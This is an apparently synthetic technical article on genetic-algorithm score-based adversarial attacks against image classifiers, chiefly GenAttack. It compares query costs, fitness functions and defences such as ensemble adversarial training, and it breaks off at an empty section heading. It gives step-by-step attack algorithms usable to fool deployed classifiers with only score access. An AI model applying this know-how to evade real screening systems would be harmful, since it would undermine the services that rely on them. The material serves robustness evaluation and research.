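# Genetic-algorithm score-based attacks on image and speech classifiers

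## Adversarial examples, score access and genetic search

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer about it. In a photograph of a dog, the change can be too faint for a person to see, yet the classifier reports some other object. Speech recognisers can be fooled too. The US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) describes a method for making a waveform that closely resembles an existing recording but is transcribed as any text the attacker chooses. Researchers demonstrated adversarial examples against spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to build them for neural networks. They computed the gradient, which shows how each part of the input affects the model's output, and used it to change the input in ways that push the output towards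 a wrong answer.

Computing a gradient requires full knowledge of the model's structure and weights, but a genetic attack works without it. The attacker keeps a small set of altered inputs, submits each one to the model, reads the scores it returns, and recombines the better inputs until the model gives the wrong answer.

### The goal and the perturbation limit

An image classifier takes an input x, gives each of its K classes a score between 0 and 1, and outputs the class with the highest score. An untargeted attack succeeds if the output is any wrong class. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong class, t, which the attacker chose beforehand. The difference matters a good deal on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that a German shepherd classified as a Doberman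 counts as an untargeted success, though the mistake means little. They therefore attack ImageNet models with randomly chosen targets, which is strictly harder. For a defender, however, resisting untargeted attacks is the stronger claim.

Early work asked for changes that the human eye cannot perceive. An algorithm cannot check this directly, so in practice researchers use a distance between the original and altered inputs instead, as Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026) explain in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*. The usual choice is the largest change to any single value, called the ℓ∞ norm, which is capped by the perturbation limit ε.

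If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.05 allows a shift of 12.75 on the 0 to 255 scale. A red value of 120 may then end up anywhere from 108 to 132, and every other value in the image may move by as much at the same time. Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018) use this limit for ImageNet in *GenAttack*, a genetic attack on image classifiers. They note that it falls within the range of a 2017 competition, where the maximum shift varied between 4 and 16 on the same scale.

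Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call a cap of this kind a highly limited picture of real threats, because real attackers need not keep their changes small. They defend it by arguing that a model that fails under small bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too. The cap is also easy to exceed by accident. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, had to correct an earlier version of their results because the code ran the attack in several stages and measured each stage's change from the previous stage's output. After k stages, the total change could reach k times the limit. They now recommend saving the finished examples to disk and checking them with a separate script.

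### What the attacker can observe

A threat model describes the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Three levels of knowledge matter here. With full access, also called white-box or open-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. With score access, the attacker submits inputs and reads the scores. With label access, the attacker learns only the final answer. NIST calls attacks that use score access score-based and those that use label access decision-based.

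GenAttack is a score-based attack. Alzantot and colleagues describe the target as a function f that maps an input of d values to K scores, and the attacker can only evaluate f. The attacker cannot see the weights, the training data or any intermediate values, including the logits, which are the raw numbers that the network's last step converts into scores. One evaluation of the model on one input is called a query.

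Queries take time and often cost money. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) cites a commercial image-screening service that charged upwards of $2.40 per thousand predictions, so an attack of a million queries would cost about $2,400. Real services may also withhold some or all scores. Google's Cloud Vision service gave scores for only some of the top classes, and Google Photos showed labels without scores.

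Ilyas and colleagues measured how much each loss of information hinders an attack. They ran targeted attacks at ε = 0.05 on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, with 1,000 images for the two kinds of score access and 100 for label access.

| What the attacker receives | Attacks that succeeded | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
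| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

Hiding the scores raised the median number of queries more than two-hundredfold but stopped few attacks. A model's owner who returns only labels therefore mostly delays attacks. The table gives evaluators a reason to use the scores of the model under test, which they can usually read.

The problem for a targeted score-based attack is then as follows. Given an input x, a target class t, a perturbation limit ε and a query budget Q, find an input x′ such that

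‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, and fₜ(x′) > fⱼ(x′) for every class j other than t,

with no more than Q queries to f. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the search finds such an x′ within the budget.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

An attacker who has the model's weights defines a loss J that falls as the target class's score rises relative to the others. One backward pass through the network computes the gradient of J, which is its slope with respect to each pixel value. The attacker shifts every value slightly in the direction that lowers J, clips the result to within ε of the original, and repeats. This procedure, called projected gradient descent, is the standard attack with full access to the model.

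Without the weights, the attacker has to measure each slope. The direct method nudges one value up and then down by a tiny amount h and compares the results:

slope for value i ≈ [J(x + h·eᵢ) − J(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here eᵢ stands for a change of one unit in value i and none elsewhere. Each slope requires two queries. An input to Inception-v3 has 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 values, so a single step of descent takes 536,406 queries. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) puts one evaluation of such a model at tens of milliseconds. If the queries ran one after another at 20 milliseconds each, a single step would take about three hours, and an attack can need hundreds of steps.

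ZOO (zeroth order optimisation) avoids the full measurement by picking 128 values at random in each round, estimating their slopes, and updating only those. A round then takes about 256 queries but adjusts fewer than one in two thousand of the image's values. To compensate, Chen and colleagues search over a coarser grid of changes, for instance 32 × 32 × 3, which they enlarge to the size of the image. On finer grids they also sample more often from regions where earlier changes were large, usually near the main object.

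Ilyas and colleagues took another route, which borrows from a family of methods known as natural evolution strategies. Instead of nudging one pixel value, they nudge all of them at once in a random direction u, then in the opposite direction, and record the difference in the target class's score. A direction that raises the score a lot gets a large weight, and one that lowers it gets a negative weight. The weighted average of n such directions estimates the gradient:

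gradient ≈ (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [fₜ(x + σuᵢ) − fₜ(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

The symbol σ sets the size of the nudge, and each uᵢ contains independent random numbers from a normal distribution. For small σ, the difference in brackets is close to 2σ times the slope along uᵢ. Multiplying that slope by uᵢ and averaging over many random directions cancels the components perpendicular to the gradient and leaves the gradient. The estimate is noisy, but it takes only 2n queries, without going through the pixels one by one. The attacker then uses projected gradient descent as before. The median of 11,550 queries for a complete targeted attack in the table above comes from this method, and is about a forty-sixth of the number that one full coordinate-by-coordinate step would need.

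### Genetic algorithms

Both methods use scores to estimate a gradient, a step that evolutionary search skips. The simplest evolutionary search is the (1+1) evolution strategy, in which the attacker adds random noise to a single candidate and keeps the new version if it scores better.

A genetic algorithm keeps several candidates at once and combines them. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general loop: start with a population, select parents by fitness, produce offspring by variation, choose which candidates survive, and repeat. In an attack on a classifier, these parts take the following form.

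The population consists of N altered copies of the original input, each within ε of it. Each round of evaluating and replacing these candidates is called a generation. The attacker ranks candidates by fitness, a number computed from the model's scores, so evaluating a candidate takes one query on an ordinary model. The simplest choice of fitness is the target class's score. Selection picks parents at random, with better odds for fitter candidates. Crossover builds a child from two parents, for example by taking each pixel value from one or the other. Mutation then adds random noise to some of the child's values. Each value receives noise with probability ρ, the mutation probability, and the mutation range α sets the size of the noise as a fraction of ε. Elitism copies the best candidate unchanged into the next generation, so the best fitness never falls on a model with fixed scores.

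In a made-up example, an image has three values, ε is 0.05 and α is 0.4, so mutation noise is at most 0.02 in either direction. One parent differs from the original image by (+0.05, −0.02, +0.01) and the other by (−0.03, +0.04, −0.05). Crossover takes the first and last values from the first parent and the middle value from the second, which gives (+0.05, +0.04, +0.01). Mutation then adds 0.015 to the middle value, raising it to +0.055. This exceeds the limit ε, so the attacker clips it to +0.05. The child joins the next generation, and the attacker queries the classifier to measure its fitness.

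The term "population" has different meanings in natural evolution strategies and genetic algorithms. In natural evolution strategies, it is a set of probes around a single current image, which the attacker averages into a gradient estimate and then discards. In a genetic algorithm, every candidate is a possible solution, and each generation can inherit useful changes from the one before. The algorithm never divides a tiny difference in score by a tiny step size h, and the scores don't have to vary smoothly with the input. They do have to differ between candidates, because if all candidates have the same fitness, selection can't favor any of them and the search becomes a random walk.

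### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Score-based genetic search is clearly useful to an attacker who cannot access the model's weights. It is also useful, for less obvious reasons that come from the history of defences, to an evaluator who owns the model and can compute every gradient.

Gradient masking is apparent robustness that comes from useless or missing gradients rather than from correct behaviour near the input. Zhang and colleagues describe it geometrically as a local gradient that no longer points usefully towards the nearest adversarial examples. Those examples still exist, but a gradient-based attack fails to find them. Athalye and colleagues distinguish three ways a defence's design can cause this. A step such as rounding has no usable derivative, random changes to the input make each gradient differ from the last, and very deep chains of computation make gradients vanish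 or explode. Of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, seven relied on one of these effects. Athalye and colleagues broke six of them completely and the seventh in part.

Gradient-free attacks offer a check for gradient masking. An attacker with the model's weights can do everything an attacker with only score access can do, and more, so gradient-based attacks should succeed at least as often as gradient-free ones. Carlini and colleagues treat the opposite result as strong evidence of gradient masking. They advise comparing the attacks on each input as well as on average, since there should be very few images on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds.

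This check is informative when a gradient-free attack succeeds, but a failed attack proves little, because defences can mislead gradient-free attacks too. Carlini and colleagues give two examples: models that threshold their scores, and models that behave randomly, against which the gradient-free attacks of 2019 did poorly. The absence of warning signs does not settle the matter either. Athalye and colleagues had listed five: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, attacks allowed unlimited changes fail to reach 100% success, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss, and a larger ε does not help the attacker. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that researchers came to treat this list as a sufficient test, though it does not capture every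 case.

Evaluators therefore ask for an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence and run against the complete defended model. A known attack with default settings does not qualify, whether or not it uses gradients. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented thirteen published defences whose original evaluations had already included attempts at adaptive attacks, and concluded that designing such attacks cannot be automated. For example, the defence that Zhang and colleagues examined kept 62% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, at ε = 8/255. The defence combined predictions from several layers of a network and several noisy versions of the image. Zhang and colleagues built an adaptive attack by replacing the step that masked the gradients with a plain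 average and averaging over the randomness. The resulting images reduced the real defence's accuracy to 11%.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still counts adversarial training (training a model on adversarial examples) among the few defences that withstand adaptive attacks, though it scales poorly and reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. Some recent defences target score-based attacks by distorting the scores the classifier returns. If the distortion is random, an attacker can average it out by querying the same input several times. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes a defence designed to survive averaging by using a distortion that always pushes the search in the same wrong direction.

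## How GenAttack works and what it achieved on images

GenAttack applies the genetic loop to targeted attacks on image classifiers. Alzantot and colleagues chose a genetic algorithm in 2018 because they expected a group of candidates to get stuck less often than a single candidate, which can reach a point where every small change makes it worse. They also expected the algorithm to cope with gradient masking.

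### The algorithm step by step

The user supplies an image, a target class t, the limit ε and a population size N. GenAttack then proceeds as follows.

1. It makes N copies of the image and adds uniform random noise to each, within ε of the original values.
2. It queries the classifier on each candidate and computes the candidate's fitness from the scores.
3. If the classifier assigns the fittest candidate to class t, the attack stops and returns that candidate.
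4. Otherwise it copies the fittest candidate unchanged into the next generation.
5. It converts the fitness values into probabilities and uses them to draw N − 1 pairs of parents.
6. Each pair produces one child, which takes each pixel value from one parent or the other.
7. Each of the child's values receives random noise of at most αε, with probability ρ.
8. It clips the child's values to within ε of the original image and returns to step 2.

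The fitness of a candidate x compares the target class with its strongest rival:

fitness(x) = log fₜ(x) − log max fⱼ(x), where the maximum runs over every class j other than t

Alzantot and colleagues found this more efficient than using the target's score alone, because it also rewards a candidate for lowering the score of the class that currently leads. The logarithms avoid numerical problems when scores are tiny. A fitness of zero means the target and its rival are tied, so the attack succeeds as soon as any candidate's fitness rises above zero.

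Step 5 uses the softmax function, which gives candidate i the probability

pᵢ = exp(Fᵢ) / Σ exp(Fₖ)

where Fᵢ is its fitness and the sum runs over the whole population. In step 6, a pair with selection probabilities p₁ and p₂ passes on each pixel value from the first parent with probability p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). This is the rule in the code that Alzantot and colleagues released; the paper prints it with raw fitness values, which goes wrong when they are negative.

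The code differs from the description in other ways that matter to anyone who reuses it. It adds starting noise to each value only with probability ρ, so most of a large image may start out unchanged. It clips a candidate only when it builds the image for the classifier, so the stored change can drift beyond ε. The returned image stays within the limit, so an evaluator should check that image and not the stored change. The code also reports N − 1 queries per generation, plus one for the first generation, on the grounds that the best candidate's score is already known. But it evaluates all N candidates each time, so the model receives more queries than the attack reports.

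### One generation by hand

This example uses an image of four grey pixels with values 0.20, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.98, on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier has three classes and correctly classifies the image as a cat. The attacker wants it classified as a dog and uses N = 3, ρ = 0.25 and, as in the earlier example, ε = 0.05 and α = 0.4. All scores are made up.

| Candidate | Change to the four pixels | Cat | Dog | Fox | Fitness | Chance of selection |
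|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.04, −0.02, +0.01, −0.03 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.69 | 50% |
| B | −0.01, +0.05, −0.04, +0.02 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 | −1.61 | 20% |
| C | +0.03, +0.02, −0.05, +0.01 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.09 | −1.20 | 30% |

Candidate A's fitness is log 0.30 − log 0.60 = −0.69. The softmax cancels the logarithm, so each candidate's chance of selection is proportional to its dog score divided by its cat score. These ratios are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, which add up to 1, so they are also the selection probabilities. No candidate has a fitness above zero, so the attack continues. Candidate A, the fittest, moves to the next generation unchanged, and two children fill the other places.

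Suppose the first draw picks A and C. Each pixel of the child comes from A with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3), or 62.5%. Here the child happens to get its second pixel from C and the rest from A, for a change of (+0.04, +0.02, +0.01, −0.03). Mutation adds 0.018 to the first value, making it +0.058. This exceeds ε, so clipping reduces it to +0.05.

The second draw picks A and B. This child takes its first three pixels from A and its last from B, which gives (+0.04, −0.02, +0.01, +0.02). Mutation adds 0.01 to the last value, making it +0.03. That is within ε, but the pixel would be 0.98 + 0.03 = 1.01, above the maximum of 1 (white). The released code also clips pixels to their valid range, so the change goes back to +0.02.

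The attacker queries the classifier on the two children. Suppose the first scores 0.52 for cat and 0.40 for dog, a fitness of −0.26, and the second scores 0.66 and 0.22, a fitness of −1.10. The first child becomes the new best candidate, after a total of five counted queries. Its useful change to the second pixel came from C, which was worse than A overall. A search that kept only A would have had to find that change by mutation.

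### The 2018 experiments

Alzantot and colleagues attacked classifiers for three image datasets, MNIST (small greyscale scans of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 models classified 99.5% and 80% of ordinary test images correctly, and the ImageNet model, Inception-v3, classified 78.8% correctly. For each dataset, they randomly picked test images that the model classified correctly and gave each one a random target class. For comparison, they ran ZOO, the attack that estimates slopes for 128 values at a time, on the same models.

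| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images attacked | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Perturbation limit ε | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| GenAttack's query budget | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| GenAttack: success rate | 100% | 96.5% | 100% |
| GenAttack: median queries | 996 | 804 | 11,081 |
| ZOO: success rate | 98% | 93.3% | 18% |
| ZOO: median queries | 2,118,222 | 2,064,798 | 2,611,456 |

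GenAttack kept a population of six candidates, so its median query count on ImageNet corresponds to 2,216 generations. It succeeded on all 100 ImageNet images tested, a result compatible with a true success rate of about 97%.

The ImageNet median depends heavily on two refinements missing from the first version of the paper: mutation that shrinks when progress stalls, and a coarser grid for the changes. Without them, GenAttack still succeeded on all 100 images, but the median was 97,493 queries. In an example from the instructions Alzantot published with the code, getting a photograph of a squirrel classified as a parking meter took 74,171 queries without the refinements and 11,696 with them. The published commands for MNIST and CIFAR-10 use four candidates, while the paper reports six, so running them unchanged does not repeat the experiment in the table.

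### Reading the claim of 237 times fewer queries

Alzantot and colleagues report that GenAttack needed 237 times fewer queries than ZOO on ImageNet (the medians in the table give 236). Each median covers only successful runs, which means all 100 images for GenAttack but only 18 for ZOO. The ratio therefore compares the attacks on different sets of images, and the smaller set probably contains the easier ones.

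Taking the median over successful runs only makes ZOO look more efficient than it was, because it leaves out the many queries ZOO used on its 82 failures. If those runs were included, ZOO would have no median, because more than half of its runs never succeeded. The success rates at a common budget are easier to interpret. GenAttack succeeded on all 100 images within its limit of a million queries. Half of ZOO's 18 successes took more than 2.6 million queries, so ZOO can have succeeded on at most about nine images within that limit.

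*AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018) reports a much higher success rate for ZOO. It tested ZOO on the same ImageNet model with 50 images and random targets. ZOO succeeded on 76% of them, four times the rate Alzantot and colleagues found, with a similar query count (a mean of 2.2 million to the first success). Chance does not explain so large a gap between samples of 50 and 100 images, and the settings are a likelier cause. ZOO minimises a sum of two terms, one for the size of the change and one for the distance from the attacker's goal. Chen and colleagues fixed the weight of the second term on ImageNet, while Tu and colleagues multiplied it by ten after every 1,000 rounds without a success. Chen and colleagues tried only one targeted attack on ImageNet, turning a bagel into a grand piano, which first succeeded in round 15,227, or after 3.9 million queries at 256 per round.

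On the small images, the published ratios are even larger (2,126 for MNIST and 2,568 for CIFAR-10) but much less reliable. GenAttack stops at its first success, whereas ZOO continues in order to make the change smaller. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues let ZOO run for up to 1,000 rounds and repeated the whole run up to nine times with different weights, for a maximum of 2,304,000 queries. The median that Alzantot and colleagues report for ZOO is 90% of that maximum, so it almost certainly includes many queries made after the first success.

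Tu and colleagues tested ZOO on networks of the same design and counted only the queries up to the first success. ZOO needed a mean of 10,015 to 25,538 queries on CIFAR-10 and 13,325 to 35,738 on MNIST, depending on the starting weight. The comparison with GenAttack is inexact because they restricted the search to a coarser grid, which probably saved some queries, and reported means rather than medians. Even so, these figures suggest that GenAttack needs roughly ten to forty times fewer queries on small images.

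The gap is smaller still on a third measure, running time, because ZOO sends 256 queries to the graphics processor at once. A successful attack on CIFAR-10 took ZOO about 90 seconds on average and GenAttack about 4 seconds, a factor of roughly 25. Alzantot and colleagues point out that ZOO would lose this benefit against a real service, where an attacker would have to send queries one after another. An evaluator with a local copy of the model can still send them in batches.

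### Gradient estimation with fewer queries

ZOO was an inefficient opponent by the time GenAttack appeared. Two other groups had cut the cost of estimating gradients in the same year, and Alzantot and colleagues compared GenAttack with both on ImageNet. One was the natural evolution strategies attack of Ilyas and colleagues. The other was AutoZOOM, in which Tu and colleagues replaced ZOO's slope-by-slope measurement with a single random direction u:

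gradient ≈ b · [J(x + βu) − J(x)] / β · u

Here J is the quantity to be minimised, β is a small step and b is a scaling factor. Each estimate takes two queries and is very rough. AutoZOOM uses these estimates until it finds a first adversarial example, then averages estimates over several directions to shrink the change to the image. It also searches for a change with 1.15% as many values as the image, and enlarges it to the image's size either by simple interpolation or with an autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild images from a compressed form.

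| Attack on Inception-v3 | Queries in the GenAttack comparison | Queries in the attack's own paper |
|---|---|---|
| GenAttack | 11,081 | 11,081 (median, 100 images) |
| AutoZOOM | 13,099 | 13,525 with autoencoder, 14,229 with interpolation (means, 50 images) |
| Ilyas and colleagues | 14,737 | 11,550 (median, 1,000 images) |

The GenAttack paper reports that on ImageNet the attack used 15% fewer queries than AutoZOOM and 25% fewer than the attack of Ilyas and colleagues. These margins are small for a sample of 100 images, since the number of queries varies widely from one image to the next. The 25% margin nearly disappears if GenAttack is compared with the median that Ilyas and colleagues measured themselves, on ten times as many images. The three attacks were probably about equally efficient on ImageNet. On small images, AutoZOOM may have needed fewer queries than GenAttack. Tu and colleagues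 report that with its best settings it needed a mean of 259 on CIFAR-10 and 510 on MNIST, both below GenAttack's medians.

The attacks also differ in how much they change the image. GenAttack and the attack of Ilyas and colleagues may change any value by up to ε, and they do not favour smaller changes within that limit. ZOO and AutoZOOM have no such limit. They minimise the squared Euclidean distance, which is the sum of the squares of all the changes, so they tend to leave most of the image nearly untouched but may change a few values by more than ε. For a fair comparison with ZOO, Alzantot and colleagues set ε to the average of the largest single change in ZOO's successful examples. This matches the largest change but not the Euclidean distance. If the changes to an Inception-v3 input are spread evenly between −0.05 and +0.05, the Euclidean distance from the original is about 15. Chen and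 colleagues got it down to 3.4 for the bagel with ZOO.

AutoZOOM's measured distortion also differs between papers, and is lower in the results of Tu and colleagues than in the GenAttack comparison. A tester who needs the smallest overall change would therefore have reason to prefer AutoZOOM at an equal number of queries, while one who must stay within a fixed ε would prefer GenAttack or the attack of Ilyas and colleagues.

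All of these measurements date from 2018, and attacks have since come to need fewer queries. In *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) ran Square Attack, a random search that pastes coloured squares onto the image, at ε = 0.05. It needed a median of 31 queries on Inception-v3 and 102 on ViT-B/16, a newer, transformer-based classifier. Those attacks were untargeted, which makes them far easier than GenAttack's, and Krone and colleagues did not test GenAttack. Their results do show that the figure of 11,081 queries cannot be used to estimate how long an undefended model withstands an attacker who will accept any wrong answer.

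### The attack on ensemble adversarial training

Alzantot and colleagues also ran GenAttack on an Inception-v3 model with what they considered the best available defence for ImageNet. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) introduced this defence in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* after finding a flaw in the usual way of training large models on adversarial examples. To save time, developers generated those examples with a single gradient step. A model can score well in such training without becoming robust if its loss curves so sharply around each image that a single step fails to produce an effective adversarial example.

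This flaw is a case of gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues exposed it with transferred examples, which an attacker builds on one model and submits to another. They allowed changes of up to 16 on a scale of 256. The adversarially trained Inception-v3 misclassified 26.6% of the examples built with its own gradients and 36.3% of those built on a different, undefended network, so the attack worked better without access to the model than with it.

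Ensemble adversarial training trains a model partly on adversarial examples generated from other, fixed models. The model cannot weaken these examples by distorting its own gradients, so it has to learn to classify them correctly. One model trained this way won the first round of a 2017 competition in which attackers had no access to the defended models' internals.

GenAttack succeeded on 95 of 100 images against the ensemble-trained Inception-v3, at a median of 21,966 queries. The images and targets were the same as before, so the defence stopped five attacks and roughly doubled the queries for the rest. The first version of the paper, which tested the attack without the refinements, reports 93% success at a median of 163,995 queries, and 88% on a second defended network.

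The result is consistent with the experiments of Tramèr and colleagues, which measured robustness to non-interactive attackers, who prepare an example elsewhere and submit it once. GenAttack instead adjusts its candidates thousands of times using the defended model's own scores. The result also does not show that the defence masks gradients, because a white-box attack succeeded on all 100 images. An evaluator with the weights would therefore have found this model's weakness without GenAttack. GenAttack showed that an attacker can exploit it using only the scores, with about 22,000 queries. The JPEG and colour-depth defences that Alzantot and colleagues also attacked do block ordinary gradients, so they test the value of a gradient-free search more directly.

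Adversarial training has improved a great deal since 2017. Krone and colleagues tested their new score-based attack on 100 CIFAR-10 images against one of the most robust public models, trained for ε = 8/255. The attack succeeded on 18% of the images within 10,000 queries, even though any wrong class counted as a success. Projected gradient descent, with full gradient access and the same number of steps, also succeeded on 18%.

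## Choosing the fitness function, selection and crossover

The choices of fitness function, selection rule and crossover rule depend on one another. For example, rescaling the fitness values can change which parents the attack picks even if the candidates' ranking stays the same.

### Measuring progress towards the target

A targeted attack can use any of the following as the fitness of a candidate x with target class t:

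| Fitness | Formula |
|---|---|
| Target probability | fₜ(x) |
| Log-odds | log fₜ(x) − log Σ fⱼ(x), summed over every class j other than t |
| Log margin | log fₜ(x) − log max fⱼ(x), with the maximum over the same classes |

GenAttack uses both logarithmic forms. Alzantot and colleagues define fitness in general as the log-odds, and their released code computes it the same way. They use the log margin, as in the four-pixel example above, when they test a randomised defence. Candidate A in that example had a log margin of −0.69, and its log-odds would be log 0.30 − log 0.70 = −0.85.

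If the classifier's scores add up to 1, the other classes' scores total 1 − fₜ, where fₜ is the target probability. The log-odds then depends only on fₜ and always rises with it, so log-odds and target probability rank candidates identically. Rewarding a fall in the other classes' total adds nothing, because that total already falls whenever fₜ rises. The advantage that Alzantot and colleagues found must come from the size of the differences between fitness values, which softmax selection depends on.

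At the start of a targeted attack, those differences are tiny in raw probability. A classifier that is confident about a photograph may give a randomly chosen target a score of one in ten thousand. Suppose three candidates have target probabilities of 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0010. The third is ten times as good as the first, but softmax selection on the raw probabilities barely distinguishes them:

| Target probability | Chance of selection using raw probability | Chance of selection using log-odds |
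|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 33.32% | 7.7% |
| 0.0002 | 33.33% | 15.4% |
| 0.0010 | 33.35% | 76.9% |

Multiplying the raw probabilities by a large constant before the softmax would restore the contrast, but only at this stage. The constant would have to be about 2,560 to make the third candidate ten times as likely to be a parent as the first. Later in the attack, the same constant would make a candidate at 0.45 more than 10⁵⁵ times as likely to be chosen as one at 0.40, whereas using the log-odds would make it 1.2 times as likely.

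The logarithm works at both stages because of how a classifier produces its scores. Its last step applies the softmax function to the logits z, so every score has the form exp(z) divided by the same total. In a difference of logarithms the total cancels:

log fₜ − log fⱼ = zₜ − zⱼ

An attacker who sees only probabilities can recover the differences between logits. Suppose a change to the image raises the target class's logit by 0.5 and leaves the others alone. The target's log-odds rise by 0.5 whatever its starting probability, but its probability rises by about 0.000065 if it was 0.0001 and by about 0.12 if it was 0.40.

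Taking logarithms does not help if the service rounds the target score to zero, which happens below 0.0005 when scores are reported to three decimals. Alzantot and colleagues add 10⁻³⁰ to each score in their code so that the logarithm is defined. This gives every candidate with a reported score of zero a fitness of about −69, so all of them are equally likely to be parents. The first candidate to reach a reported 0.001 has a fitness of −6.9, a large enough lead that it is selected as both parents of every child.

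The log margin, unlike the log-odds, can rank candidates differently from the target's probability. Suppose candidate A gives the target a probability of 0.30 and the leading class 0.60, while candidate B gives the target 0.28 and the leading class 0.32, with the rest spread over many classes. A has the higher log-odds (−0.85 against −0.94), but B has the higher log margin (−0.13 against −0.69) and is much closer to success. The log margin also crosses zero exactly when the attack succeeds, whereas the log-odds may still be negative. Among a thousand classes, for example, the target may lead with a probability of 0.20, which gives a log-odds of −1.39. An attack that uses the log-odds therefore has to check the predicted label, as the released code does.

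These are reasons to prefer the log margin on a dataset with many classes, though Alzantot and colleagues give no figures comparing it with the log-odds. However, the log margin does not reward lowering the score of a class that is currently in third place but may soon become the main rival.

Not all reimplementations of GenAttack keep the logarithm. Huawei's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.black.genetic_attack* (2019), part of a library for testing models, computes fitness as the target probability minus the sum of all the others. That equals 2fₜ − 1, so it has the same problem as the raw probability. With the library's default settings, a candidate with a target probability of 0.0010 is only 0.6% more likely to become a parent than one with 0.0001. The attack still keeps its best candidate, but it picks parents almost at random until the target probability is substantial. The code also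 never clips the accumulated change back to ε after mutation, so users of this version should measure the total change in the finished images before reporting a success rate.

### Penalising the size of the change

Some attacks, unlike GenAttack, also reward smaller changes by subtracting a penalty from the fitness. Chen, Su and colleagues (2019), in *POBA-GA*, a different group from the one behind ZOO, designed a mainly untargeted attack that adds this penalty only after it has fooled the classifier. Until then, fitness is the score of the strongest wrong class minus the score of the correct class, in raw probabilities. After a success it becomes

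fitness = (top wrong score − correct score) − α · Z / Zmax

where Z measures the size of the candidate's change, Zmax is the largest Z in the generation that first succeeded, and α sets the weight of the penalty. The delay means that the penalty cannot hold the attack back while it looks for its first adversarial example.

The measure Z passes the change at each pixel through an S-shaped curve and adds up the results. With the settings Chen and colleagues used in attacks, a change of 0.1 on the 0 to 1 scale contributes 0.14, 0.2 contributes 0.45, and 0.4 contributes 0.91. The curve flattens for large changes because, they argue, people can hardly tell one very strong change from another.

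In a test on VGG19, an ImageNet classifier, attacks using Z and attacks using a penalty based on Euclidean distance both succeeded on 96% of images after running for 5,000 queries per image. The final changes were 25% smaller with Z, even when measured by Euclidean distance. The test used the same α for both penalties, but the two measures shrink at different rates as the change gets smaller, so the same α does not penalize changes equally. A larger α for the Euclidean penalty might have closed the gap.

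POBA-GA spends most of its queries making the change to the input smaller. On VGG19 it needed a mean of 536 queries to fool the classifier and 3,786 in total, so 86% of the queries came after the first success. Those later queries are unnecessary for someone testing robustness within a fixed ε. POBA-GA also has no fixed ε. Chen and colleagues keep changes small by starting with small ones, but mutation can repeatedly multiply a pixel's change by up to two. Its success rates therefore cannot be compared with GenAttack's as if both attacks had the same limit.

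For targeted attacks, POBA-GA's fitness function compares the target class's score with the original class's, which is a poor measure of progress once a third class has the highest score. If the target scores 0.35, the original class 0.05 and a third class 0.60, the difference is 0.30 in the target's favor, but the attack has not succeeded. On 50 ImageNet images, the targeted version succeeded 80% to 84% of the time, depending on the classifier, compared with 95% to 98% for the untargeted version. Targeted attacks are harder anyway, so the fitness function may explain only part of the gap.

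Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper (2022), in *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances*, apply a penalty from the start. Their untargeted attack, called QuEry Attack, minimises

f_y(x′) − max f_c(x′) + λ · ‖x′ − x‖₂

Here y is the correct class, the maximum runs over all other classes, f gives the logits, and the last term is λ times the Euclidean distance from the original image. Lapid and colleagues assume that the attacker can see the logits, but the first two terms are a difference of logits, which the attacker can also compute from probabilities. They added the distance term after noticing that most of their evolved examples lay at the edge of the permitted range.

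The penalty weight λ is 1 throughout, but its effect varies greatly between images. At ε = 6/255, the largest possible distance is about 12.2 for an Inception-v3 input and 1.3 for a CIFAR-10 image. The penalty can therefore outweigh a difference of several logits on ImageNet but only about one on CIFAR-10. It can also make the attack prefer a candidate that is further from success. A candidate 2 logits short of success at distance 10 has a total of 12, while one 3 logits short at distance 8 has a total of 11, so the attack prefers the second.

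The penalty can also make the attack return an image that doesn't fool the classifier. The printed pseudocode stops when any candidate succeeds, then returns the candidate with the best fitness. These may be different images, because a correctly classified candidate can have better total fitness if it is close to the original. An implementation should return the candidate that succeeded, as GenAttack's released code does.

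When ε is fixed and queries are limited, the simplest fitness function is a log margin with no penalty. A tester who also wants small changes can add the penalty after the first success, as POBA-GA does, and report the queries for the two stages separately.

### Selection and temperature

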